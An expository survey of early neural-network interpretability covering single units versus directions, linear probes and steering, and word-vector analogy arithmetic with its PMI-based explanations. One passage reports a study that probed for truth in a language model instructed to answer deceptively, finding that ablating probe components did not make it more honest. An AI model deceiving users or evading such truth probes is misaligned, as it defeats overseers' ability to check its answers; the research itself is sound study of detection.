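# Early Control of Neural Networks by Single Units and Directions: Word-Vector Arithmetic, the Sentiment Neuron, Image-Generator Directions and Plug-and-Play Text Generation

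## How a concept can be read from a network and changed in it

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the opening of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. In between, it computes a series of long lists of numbers. Its designers choose the arithmetic that leads from one list to the next. Training then adjusts the constants in that arithmetic until the outputs are good, and nobody decides what any particular number in the lists will stand for. Many of the individual numbers do not correspond to anything a person could easily name.

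Between 2013 and 2021, researchers found several human concepts in single units or directions inside neural networks. In word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, the step from "man" to "woman" resembled the step from "king" to "queen". In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found that one of 4,096 numbers in a network they had trained on Amazon product reviews tracked whether a review was favourable or hostile. In image generators, moving the input in one direction could change a single attribute of the picture. A researcher who knows which numbers represent a concept can also change them and see whether the output changes accordingly, without retraining the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) lists results like these among the observations behind the now common view that networks represent concepts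 as directions.

### Four kinds of network

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. The piece may be a byte, a word or a token (a word or a fragment of one). To generate text, a program draws a piece according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Some language models, such as BERT, instead fill in a blank in the middle of a sentence, but they also output probabilities over words.

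Recurrent networks are the older way to build a language model. A recurrent network reads one piece at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from step to step. *LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for looking at such states, gives the rule as

h_t = RNN(x_t, h_{t−1}),

where x_t is the vector for the piece at step t. Whatever the network retains of the earlier text, it has to carry in that state. The most common variety, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, keeps two vectors at each step, a cell state and a hidden state, and one can inspect either. The review network of Radford and colleagues is an LSTM that reads text byte by byte, so its 4,096 numbers form a running summary of the review up to that point.

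A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers, the latent code, into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. After training, only the generator is used to make images. In a GAN, the vector to inspect is the latent code, which is the generator's input, and a researcher can choose it freely.

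Transformers, the networks behind today's chat assistants, keep a separate running vector at every token position. This is the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, each layer reads from the stream and adds its results back to it:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (attention output of layer ℓ) + (feed-forward output of layer ℓ).

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in that list, and maps the result back to the size of the stream. Researchers can therefore look for a concept in at least two places in a transformer, the stream and the longer list inside the block.

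### Units and directions

A unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of such a vector. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines it as the output of a single dimension of any component in a network. A layer in BERT-base has 768 units. A unit's value on a given input is its activation, a term also used for the whole vector of values in a layer. A direction is a vector in the layer's vector space along which a concept varies, and it usually combines many units.

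Suppose there are two units, the direction for favourable sentiment is d = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation on some review is h = (2, 1). To read the sentiment, we multiply the vectors coordinate by coordinate and add the products: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Because d has length 1, this sum is the projection of h on d. By the usual convention, which *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) states, a positive projection indicates that the concept is present and a negative one indicates its opposite, if the concept has one.

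Adding a multiple of the direction d strengthens the concept. Adding 3d to (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), and the projection rises by 3, to 5.0. Subtracting the projection times the direction removes the concept. This gives (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose projection on d is 0.

Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the length of h, so it depends only on the directions of the two vectors. For h = (2, 1), it is about 0.89. Doubling h would double the projection but leave the cosine similarity unchanged.

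Now suppose the network stored sentiment in the first unit alone. The direction would be (1, 0), the reading would be the value of that unit, 2, and one could set it to 5 or 0 without changing the second unit. A single unit is therefore a special case of a direction that runs along an axis. Clamping means holding a unit at a chosen value while the network runs. Radford and colleagues clamped their sentiment unit at +1 or −1 for every step, and the network wrote reviews with the matching sentiment. Ablation removes a unit by clamping it at zero, or a direction by subtracting the component along it, to show what the network loses.

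Problems arise when a researcher treats a concept that lies along a mixed direction as if one unit represented it. Suppose the same two units also represent the formality of the text, along e = (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to d.

| Change | New activation | Sentiment (along d) | Formality (along e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Add 3d | (3.8, 3.4) | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Remove the component along d | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −1.0 |
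| Clamp the first unit at 7 | (7, 1) | 5.0 | −5.0 |
| Clamp the first unit at 0 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Clamping the first unit at 7 raises sentiment as much as adding 3d does, but it also changes formality, which is called entanglement. Clamping the unit at zero leaves some of the sentiment and flips the sign of formality.

Whether we should expect concepts to line up with single units depends on the part of the network. Inside a transformer's feed-forward block, the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which, as Barez and colleagues explain, makes the axes special. In the residual stream, no operation singles out the axes, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring weights and get the same computation. If a network stores more concepts than it has units (superposition), the concepts also cannot each have their own axis or all be perpendicular to one another.

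Early evidence from image classifiers is mixed on whether single units are more meaningful than random directions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the images of handwritten digits that most strongly activated a random direction looked as coherent as those that most strongly activated a single unit. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that single units were more specialised towards particular classes of image than random directions were, although the two differed little in their effect on overall accuracy. The results may be compatible, since the 2013 comparison relied on what people could recognise in the images and the 2018 one on how much accuracy the classifier lost when a unit or direction was removed.

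One simple way to find a concept's direction is to average the activations over texts that show the concept and subtract the average over texts that do not. Another is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations while the network stays fixed. If the probe is linear, its weights form a direction. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers, which take a reading without influencing what they measure. For finding single units, the penalty placed on the probe's weights during training matters. Sajjad and colleagues note that one common penalty (L1) drives most of the weights to zero and so picks out a few specialised units, while another (L2) spreads the weight over groups of units.

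### Readable, used, controllable

A concept can be readable, used or controllable at a given place in a network, and these are separate claims. It is readable there if one can predict it from the activations. It is used there if the network's later computation depends on it. It is controllable there if changing the activations changes the concept in the output and little else. A probe that finds sentiment shows only that sentiment is readable at that place.

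*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can modify it. The philosophy paper *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses the information to perform its task.

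The two-unit network shows how a probe can read a concept that the network does not use. Suppose that everything downstream depends only on the projection along e. A probe would still read sentiment along d without error, and adding 3d would still move its reading from 2.0 to 5.0, but the output would not change. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that, because the probe and the network are trained separately, a good score shows that the activations correlate with a property but not whether the network uses that property in its predictions.

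Real networks do carry information that their task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing, and did about as well on networks whose training data mixed the tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors with which the networks started. When the word vectors started from random values, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 per cent. In an artificial version of the task, the researchers inserted a meaningless letter at random into half of the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance too.

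A more direct way to test whether a network uses a concept is to remove the concept and measure how well the network still does its own task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always giving the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the resulting vectors. A probe could recognise the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy (always giving the most common answer scores 59), but removing that information left word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94 per cent. Removing fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe could identify with 90 per cent accuracy, cut word prediction accuracy to 12 per cent.

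Only the drop from 56 to 12 per cent is evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, because the procedure removed 585 directions, and removing 585 random ones already lowered word prediction to 56 per cent. For the grammatical relations between words, the procedure removed 738 directions and lowered prediction to 7 per cent, but random removal lowered it to 12, so little can be concluded. The result for phrase boundaries covers only the vectors just before the final prediction, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the information in earlier layers.

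Probes can still help find what a network relies on. Belinkov also describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to correct a language model's activations, after which the model did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Sometimes, then, a network does use the information at the place where a probe can read it, but one has to intervene to find out. This is also true of single units. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that the information units encode is not the same as the information the model uses.

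The components that a probe relies on to read a concept may not be the ones that most affect the network's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a transformer from Google, while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations into many small components and ranked these twice, by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 components were in the top 200 of both rankings. Ablating shared components changed the answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, compared with 6 per cent for components that only the probe relied on and 1 per cent for random ones.

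So the model did use the shared components, but removing them mainly made it answer "False" more often. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The answers became no more accurate, so the removal gave no sign of making the model more honest.

The same push can have different effects on different inputs. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) breaks the effect of a small push along a direction into three factors that are multiplied together. Capacity is how strongly the later layers react to movement along that direction. Responsiveness depends on the text so far, and is low when the words that express the concept are almost impossible or almost certain at that point. Alignment is whether the reaction favours those words over others. Across four language models and 50 concepts, low capacity cut the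 effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness by 95 per cent, while low alignment could reverse it, so that pushing towards a concept suppressed it. The measure counts only words that tend to express the concept, so it may miss effects on style or argument. Even so, a direction seems unlikely to work as a dial with a fixed scale if its effect depends this much on the context.

Changing a concept should also change little else in the network. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of language models' errors on medical questions, reports that 88 per cent of the signal in the contrast used for steering was shared with computation the task needed. Erasing the concept lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

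## Word analogies by vector arithmetic: the 2013 results and their explanation

The idea that a concept has a direction became widely known through word vectors. Lee and colleagues think the 2013 "king" and "queen" result, which came from the vectors of a recurrent language model, probably did much to make the idea prominent. Nobody had trained the network to arrange words so that vector arithmetic would solve analogies, and it took several years of theoretical work to explain reasonably well why the words ended up arranged that way.

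### How predicting words produces vectors

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took their vectors from a recurrent network that predicts the next word. The network receives each word as a long list w(t) with one place for every word in the vocabulary. All places hold 0 except the current word's, which holds 1. The network then computes

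s(t) = f(U w(t) + W s(t−1))

y(t) = g(V s(t)),

where s(t) is the hidden state and y(t) gives a probability for every possible next word. The function f squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and g rescales the outputs so that they add up to 1. U, W and V are tables of constants that training adjusts. Because w(t) contains a single 1, multiplying it by U simply picks out one column of U. That column is the word's vector, and it is the same wherever the word occurs.

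Training raises the probability the network assigns to the words that actually come next. If two words tend to be followed by similar words, the network predicts well when their columns are similar, so training tends to move those columns closer together. The network receives no information about grammar or meaning. Mikolov and his co-authors trained their network on 320 million words of broadcast news with a vocabulary of 82,000, and produced vectors of 80, 320 and 640 numbers. They also combined several systems to produce vectors of 1,600 numbers.

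Training a network of this kind took about eight weeks on a single processor. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) found that most of the computation went into the hidden layer, so they removed that layer. They proposed two designs, which they later released as the program word2vec. The first, CBOW, averages the vectors of the surrounding words and predicts the word in the middle. The second, skip-gram, takes the word in the middle and predicts the words around it.

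Skip-gram gives every word two vectors, v for when it is the word in the middle and v′ for when it is a neighbour. The probability of finding word o near word i is

p(o | i) = exp(v′_o · v_i) / Σ_w exp(v′_w · v_i).

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which may have millions of words, so computing it at every training step is impractical. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with negative sampling. For each pair of words that really occur together, the program draws k random words r, and training maximises

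log σ(v′_o · v_i) + Σ_r log σ(−v′_r · v_i),

where σ is the same squeezing function as f above. The product v′_o · v_i therefore rises for real neighbours and falls for random ones. For large collections of text, k can be as small as 2 to 5. After training, researchers usually keep v and throw v′ away.

### The offset method

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig first showed "king − man + woman" on the vectors of the recurrent model, and the first word2vec paper credits them, though people often associate the example with word2vec. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) traces the geometric idea back forty years earlier, to 1973, when the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that concepts are points in a space and relations are differences between points. Completing "rat is to pig as goat is to ..." then means finding the fourth corner of a parallelogram.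 Rumelhart and Abrahamson placed their concepts by multidimensional scaling, which arranges items so that the distances between them match how different they are.

The offset method applies this to word vectors. For the question "a is to b as c is to what?", one computes

y = x_b − x_a + x_c

and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to y. Suppose that words have only two numbers each:

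man = (1, 1), woman = (1, 2.5), king = (4, 1), queen = (4, 2.5).

The offset woman − man is (0, 1.5). Adding it to king gives y = (4, 2.5), which is exactly the vector for queen, so the cosine similarity is 1. If we read the first number as royalty and the second as gender, the offset changes only gender. In real word vectors, neither royalty nor gender would usually have its own coordinate.

Real vectors also do not fit so exactly. Part of the reason is that Mikolov and colleagues first scaled every vector to length 1. If we do this to the four vectors above, y becomes about (0.634, 0.464), and no word lies exactly there. Queen is still the closest, with a cosine similarity of 0.997, but man follows at 0.988. (In practice, the search usually leaves out the three words in the question.)

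### The scores in 2013

To test the method, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig built 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "good is to better as rough is to ...", "year is to years as law is to ..." and "see is to saw as return is to ...". They took 100 frequent words from each of four classes (comparative adjectives, plural nouns, possessive nouns and base forms of verbs) and matched each word with five others from its class. The method answered 39.6 per cent of the questions correctly with 1,600-number vectors, while guessing would get a small fraction of one per cent right.

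For comparison, they tested latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that compresses a table of word counts, on the same text, and its vectors scored between 11 and 17 per cent. The gap was small at 80 numbers per vector, where the recurrent vectors scored 16.2 per cent and LSA 12.8. The recurrent vectors improved with size, reaching 34.7 per cent at 640 numbers, while LSA did best at 320 and then got worse. The 1,600-number recurrent vectors did much better on verbs (62.2 per cent) than on nouns (29.2) or adjectives (23.9).

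The test for relations of meaning came from SemEval-2012, a language-processing competition. The task is to take a few typical pairs for a relation, such as clothing and shirt, and rank other pairs, such as dish and bowl, by how well they fit it. Over 69 relations, the rankings from the 1,600-number vectors had an average correlation of 0.275 with the reference rankings, which is low but higher than the 0.230 of the best earlier system. On the task's other measure, accuracy rose from 39.5 to 41.8 per cent.

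The SemEval result is also not quite a test of the offset method given above, because the scores came from a different formula, the cosine between the two offsets, which compares only their directions. Levy and Goldberg (2014) learned this from their own trials and from the 2013 authors, as they report in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*. In their experiments with word2vec vectors, this formula scored 44.8 per cent on SemEval, against 38.5 for the offset method, but only 9.3 per cent on the 8,000 grammatical questions, against 54.0. A program that searches the whole vocabulary with this formula will find many words that lie in roughly the right direction from "king" without being close to it, so it is likely to return a female word unrelated to royalty.

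The word2vec researchers made a larger test with 19,544 questions. Of these, 8,869 concern meaning (capitals, currencies, cities and their states, family members) and the rest concern grammar. The researchers listed word pairs by hand and then combined them into questions. For example, 68 American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. Reusing pairs in this way makes the test less varied than its size suggests. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it contains only 573 different pairs and 905 different words, so one badly placed vector can make many answers wrong.

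The table below compares four networks trained on the same 320 million words, all with vectors of 640 numbers. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Network | Meaning (larger test) | Grammar (larger test) | The earlier 8,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9 | 36 | 35 |
| Feed-forward, predicting from the 8 previous words | 23 | 53 | 47 |
| CBOW | 24 | 64 | 61 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 | 56 |

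The recurrent vectors were thus weak on questions about meaning, the kind that made the method famous, and skip-gram's large gain was on these questions. Trained on 6 billion words of news, with vectors of 1,000 numbers, skip-gram answered 65.6 per cent of all questions correctly. Even a synonym of the expected word counted as wrong.

Some of the mistakes make sense. Given Japan and sushi, a skip-gram model returned tapas for France, and given copper and Cu, it returned plutonium for uranium. Mikolov and colleagues also report that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, improved accuracy by about ten percentage points. We would expect this if each pair's offset were a common direction plus noise.

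### Sums of similarities

Levy and Goldberg rewrote the offset method in a way that makes it less mysterious. When all vectors have length 1, the cosine similarity of two words is just their product. For a candidate answer d,

x_d · (x_b − x_a + x_c) = x_d · x_b − x_d · x_a + x_d · x_c.

The length of y is the same for every candidate and does not affect which one wins. So the method picks the word with the largest value of

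cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c).

In our example, this means a word similar to "woman" and "king" but not to "man". With the four toy vectors scaled to length 1, "queen" scores 0.807 − 0.974 + 0.951 = 0.784, and calculating this doesn't require offsets.

The sum also explains some failures, because one large similarity can outweigh the other two. Asked "London is to England as Baghdad is to ...", the method returned Mosul instead of Iraq. Levy and Goldberg give the similarities for one set of vectors:

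| | Mosul | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to England (added) | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| Similarity to London (subtracted) | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| Similarity to Baghdad (added) | 0.244 | 0.206 |
| Score | 0.244 | 0.217 |

Iraq is more similar to England, since both are countries, but this difference is tiny compared with the difference in similarity to Baghdad. Levy and Goldberg therefore proposed multiplying the two wanted similarities and dividing by the unwanted one, which ranks Iraq first.

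Levy and Goldberg made the vectors in this example without a neural network, by counting which words occur within two places of each word in 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. Each coordinate of a word's vector stands for one context word in one position, and its value measures how much more often that context word occurs there than chance would predict. They tested these vectors against word2vec vectors trained on the same text.

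| Vectors | Rule | 8,000 questions | 19,544 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Sum | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| Counts | Sum | 29.0% | 45.1% |
| word2vec | Product | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| Counts | Product | 56.8% | 68.2% |

With the product rule, counting does about as well as the network. Levy and Goldberg conclude that the network preserves patterns already present in the counts rather than discovering new ones. The explanation therefore has to start from the statistics of text. But the network is clearly better under the sum rule, which is equivalent to vector arithmetic, so compressing the counts into a few hundred numbers per word seems to help the arithmetic somehow.

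Both kinds of vector tended to produce the same wrong word repeatedly for a given relation. For city and state questions, the word2vec vectors returned "Fresno" as a wrong answer 82 times. Levy and Goldberg found that 39 per cent of the errors with these vectors were wrong answers that came up at least ten times for the same relation. In many such cases the method returned a typical member of the right category instead of the correct word.

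Later work also suggests that the design of the network matters little. In *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, Ri (2023) applied a very simple training objective to co-occurrence information and got competitive analogy scores while training fifty times as fast. Ri uses a weaker definition of analogy, in which the offsets are parallel but can differ in length.

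### Ratios of co-occurrence probabilities

Mikolov and colleagues gave an early explanation of why adding word vectors produces meaningful results. A word's vector determines how likely other words are to appear near it, and the vector is related to the logarithms of those probabilities. Adding two vectors therefore roughly multiplies the two sets of probabilities, and a word scores high in the product only if both vectors make it likely. This is why the sum of the vectors for "Russian" and "river" is close to the vector for "Volga River".

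For analogies, the usual argument compares how likely a context word χ is near each of the four words. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, sets it out simply. For most χ,

p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman) ≈ p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen).

If χ is "sleep", "the" or "food", both ratios are about 1. If χ is "he", "she", "dress" or "Henry", both differ from 1 by about the same factor.

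To turn this into a statement about vectors, we need pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than by chance:

PMI(w, χ) = log [ p(w, χ) / (p(w) p(χ)) ] = log [ p(χ | w) / p(χ) ].

Each word can be represented by a long vector that lists its PMI with every context word χ. Subtracting one word's vector from another's cancels p(χ), so the entry for χ becomes the logarithm of the ratio of χ's probabilities near the two words. If "she" is eight times as likely near "woman" as near "man", and also eight times as likely near "queen" as near "king", then the offsets from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" both have log 8 in the entry for "she". If the ratios match for every χ, the two offsets are identical and the four words form an exact parallelogram.

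The explanation so far applies to vectors with one coordinate per context word, but skip-gram vectors have only a few hundred coordinates. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) recounts how the two are linked. The objective of skip-gram with negative sampling reaches its optimum when v_w · v′_χ = PMI(w, χ) − log k. But a few hundred numbers per word cannot exactly reproduce a PMI table with billions of entries, and the theories differ mainly in how they deal with the error.

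Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, start from a model of how text arises. At each moment a hidden vector c represents the topic, and it drifts slowly as the text goes on. The probability of producing word w is proportional to exp(c · v_w). They assume that the word vectors point in all directions about equally, without any preferred one. One can then average over all topics, and gets, up to small errors,

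log p(w) = |v_w|² / 2d − log Z

log p(w, w′) = |v_w + v_w′|² / 2d − 2 log Z,

where d is the number of dimensions and Z is a constant. Subtracting the single-word terms from the pair term leaves PMI(w, w′) = v_w · v_w′ / d, so vectors of low dimension already have the required link to PMI.

But in Arora and colleagues' own vectors, the average error in this last formula was 17 per cent, which is more than the usual difference between the best and second-best answers to an analogy question. They explain why the arithmetic still works by treating the offset as the solution of a regression. Each of the n words χ in the vocabulary gives one noisy equation for the offset v_a − v_b. With n equations and only d unknowns, most of the noise averages out. Apart from a constant, this multiplies the relative error by √(d/n), which is about 0.07 for 300 dimensions and their vocabulary of 68,430 words.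 This averaging would also explain why compressed vectors do better at arithmetic than raw counts.

The argument assumes that the ratios match, up to noise, for the relation in question. It explains why matching ratios lead to a common direction in a low-dimensional space, but not why language has matching ratios. The assumption that word vectors are spread evenly in direction is also doubtful. Arora and colleagues found some support for it in their own vectors, but Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, cite 2017 experiments in which skip-gram vectors were not evenly spread. Allen and Hospedales object that the model gives a word the same vector as a middle word and as a neighbour, which is incompatible with real PMI tables.

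Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid a model of text and assume instead that the vectors reproduce the PMI table without error. If the neighbour vectors also span the whole space, they can prove that an analogy is exactly linear if, and only if, the ratios are equal for every word in the vocabulary. A second theorem gives a condition on the word pairs themselves. It uses the quantity

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y),

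which has to be the same for every pair in the relation. The reason is that, in their setting, the squared distance between two word vectors falls in a straight line as csPMI rises, so equal csPMI means offsets of equal length. Since equal lengths do not guarantee a parallelogram, the theorem also requires the same csPMI for the other two sides (king with man and queen with woman) and that the four words lie in one plane. It needs further assumptions too. Every word must have the same probability of occurring near itself, and a word's two vectors must be the same except for a common scale.

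These conditions hold at best roughly, but the theory predicts that relations whose pairs differ a lot in csPMI should be harder. Across the 14 relations in the word2vec test, the correlation between this variation and accuracy was −0.70. The theory also helps explain which relations fail. Rare pairs give unreliable counts, and training fits them less closely. Countries and common capitals, which occur together a median of about 3,400 times in Wikipedia, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy, while countries and currencies, with a median of 19, reached 9.2 per cent. Words with several meanings also cause errors, because their counts mix all the meanings.

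Allen and Hospedales keep the errors in the formula and ask when they are small. Their starting point is easiest to see for two words a and b that occur together near c. As Allen (2022) shows in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*,

PMI({a, b}, c) = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) + Δ_c.

The error Δ_c is zero if a and b occur independently of each other, both in general and near c. In that case, adding the two vectors describes the contexts in which both words appear. For the analogy, the derivation compares the contexts of "queen" and "man" together with those of "king" and "woman" together. If the contexts are the same, the two pairs paraphrase each other, and

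queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error.

The paraphrase error measures how much the contexts of "king" and "woman" as a pair differ from those of "queen" and "man". The dependence error arises because the words within each pair are not independent. The two pairs contribute to this error with opposite signs, so their contributions largely cancel if "king" and "woman" depend on each other about as much as "queen" and "man" do.

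This derivation assumes that sums in the full PMI table remain approximately sums after compression, but it does not require evenly spread or identical vectors. Least squares, one standard way of compressing a table, preserves the sums exactly. For word2vec, Allen and Hospedales infer the assumption from the fact that the arithmetic works. They plot the errors for the king and queen example, where the total error is smallest for "queen". Ethayarajh and colleagues note that there is no systematic evidence beyond this.

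### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, try to explain where the matching ratios come from. In their model, a word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not, written as +1 and −1. Each attribute affects which words occur together independently of the others. In the simplest version, where both values are equally common, the number

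M(i, j) = p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))

is a product with one factor per attribute. The factor for attribute k is 1 + s_k if the two words agree on it and 1 − s_k if they differ, where s_k is the strength of the attribute. If "king" and "queen" differ only in gender, and so do "man" and "woman", all the other factors cancel in the ratios, and the ratios match exactly.

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the PMI of two words becomes

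constant + Σ_k γ_k α_k(i) α_k(j), with γ_k = ½ log [ (1 + s_k) / (1 − s_k) ],

where α_k(i) is the value (+1 or −1) of attribute k for word i. Vectors with the coordinates √γ_k α_k(i) reproduce this sum. As an illustration, take strengths of 0.8 for royalty and 0.6 for gender. Then √γ is about 1.05 and 0.83, and the vectors are

man = (−1.05, −0.83), woman = (−1.05, 0.83), king = (1.05, −0.83), queen = (1.05, 0.83).

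Changing the gender of any word moves it by 1.66 along the second axis only, so king − man + woman is exactly queen. We chose these axes, and we could rotate all the vectors together without changing any of the products. Gender would then be a direction across several units, but the offsets would still be equal.

The model also predicts how analogies depend on the number of dimensions. One can break a symmetric table like M or its logarithm into eigenvectors, which are patterns of numbers over all the words, each with a weight. To make vectors with K numbers, one keeps the K patterns with the largest weights. The logarithm of M has one pattern for each attribute, besides a constant, and stronger attributes have larger weights. If K is small, the pattern for gender may be missing, and "king" and "queen" then have the same vector. As K grows, the vectors include more attributes and more analogies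 work. In the model without noise, accuracy is 100 per cent whenever K is at least d.

Without the logarithm, M has extra patterns that represent products of attributes, such as royal and feminine together. When attributes differ widely in strength, these product patterns mix with the simple ones, and accuracy falls again as K grows. Korchinski and colleagues checked this on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Accuracy rose with K for most kinds of analogy, and the logarithm of M gave better results than M itself.

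The model also fits earlier experiments in which analogies still worked after every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", was removed from the training text. In the model, such pairs make up very few of the table's entries (256 out of 65,536 with eight attributes), and the pattern for gender depends on all the entries. "King" gets its position mainly from occurring with "he" and "Henry". When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the entries for such pairs from the Wikipedia table, accuracy hardly changed. Analogies in the model also still worked despite random noise and the removal of 85 per cent of the words.

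Treating attributes as independent is a strong simplification. A word like "bank" has several meanings with different attributes, and some attributes only make sense for words that have another attribute. Korchinski and colleagues mention both problems. Their explanation still seems the most complete, because it derives the matching ratios that Arora and colleagues assume and gives the number of dimensions needed.

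### What the arithmetic leaves untouched

All of this arithmetic uses a finished table of vectors. To answer a question, a program combines three entries, compares the result with the other entries and returns the closest word. The network that produced the table does not run, so the arithmetic does not change its output. A correct answer shows that a relation such as gender can be read from the vectors, but the analogy tests cannot show whether the recurrent network uses the offset when it predicts the next word.

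Researchers have since found similar offsets elsewhere, for example among the vectors for whole sequences and sentences that *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) studies. To control an output, researchers have to feed the altered vector back into a network that uses it, as they did with generated faces starting in 2015 and later with transformer activations.

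## What the analogy tests measured, and the attempt to remove gender from word vectors

The analogy scores reported so far depend on a rule that the program may not answer with any of the three words in the question. Word vectors often get the right answer only because of this rule. A person wouldn't need it, since nobody would complete "man is to woman as king is to ..." with "king".

### The exclusion rule

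To see why, take the four toy vectors again and move "woman" closer to "man":

man = (1, 1), woman = (1, 1.6), king = (4, 1), queen = (4, 2.5).

The offset from man to woman is now (0, 0.6), which has the same direction as the offset from king to queen, (0, 1.5), but is shorter. Adding it to king gives (4, 1.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.991 with king and 0.984 with queen. The nearest word is therefore "king", and the answer is "queen" only because the rule excludes "king". In this four-word vocabulary, "queen" is the only word left after the rule excludes the other three. But in a real vocabulary, too, the answer may be "queen" only because few other words are as close to "king".

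Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested skip-gram vectors on the 19,544 word2vec questions without the rule that excludes the question words as answers. The nearest word was the third question word ("king" in our example) 93 per cent of the time and the second ("woman") 5 per cent of the time. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, tested vectors trained on Google News with and without the rule. Dropping it cut accuracy from 74 to 21 per cent, or from 75 to 47 per cent with Levy and Goldberg's product rule.

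Linzen also tried methods that should fail if correct answers depend on the offset. One ignores the first two words and returns the nearest neighbour of the third. It got 70 per cent of plurals right, because the nearest neighbour of a singular noun is often its plural. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it got 45 per cent of plurals right. But plurals were the most extreme case. Over all questions, the offset method scored 60 per cent with one set of vectors, 36 points more than the nearest-neighbour method, so the offset usually contributed something.

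Another of Linzen's tests reverses the questions, for example by going from countries to capitals instead of from capitals to countries. If "Athens is to Greece" has the same offset as "Baghdad is to Iraq", this should not affect accuracy, since the offset only changes sign. But accuracy fell by 11 points on average. For American cities and their states it fell from 69 to 17 per cent, which is understandable because many cities share a state and their offsets cannot all be equal. But it also fell from 90 to 53 per cent for common capitals, where each country has only one. The relations whose accuracy fell most on reversal tended to be the ones where the nearest-neighbour method's accuracy also fell most (a correlation of 0.72). The score therefore depends partly on which other words lie near the third word in the question.

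### Which relations fail

The word2vec questions cover only 14 relatively easy relations. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used a larger test called BATS, with 40 relations of 50 word pairs each and about 98,000 questions. They found that accuracy falls as the correct answer gets further from the question words. This is a problem for relations that change a word's part of speech, because words like "happy" and "happiness" appear in different kinds of context and so tend to lie further apart than "man" and "woman", which occur with many of the same verbs. Accuracy is also low for synonyms and opposites.

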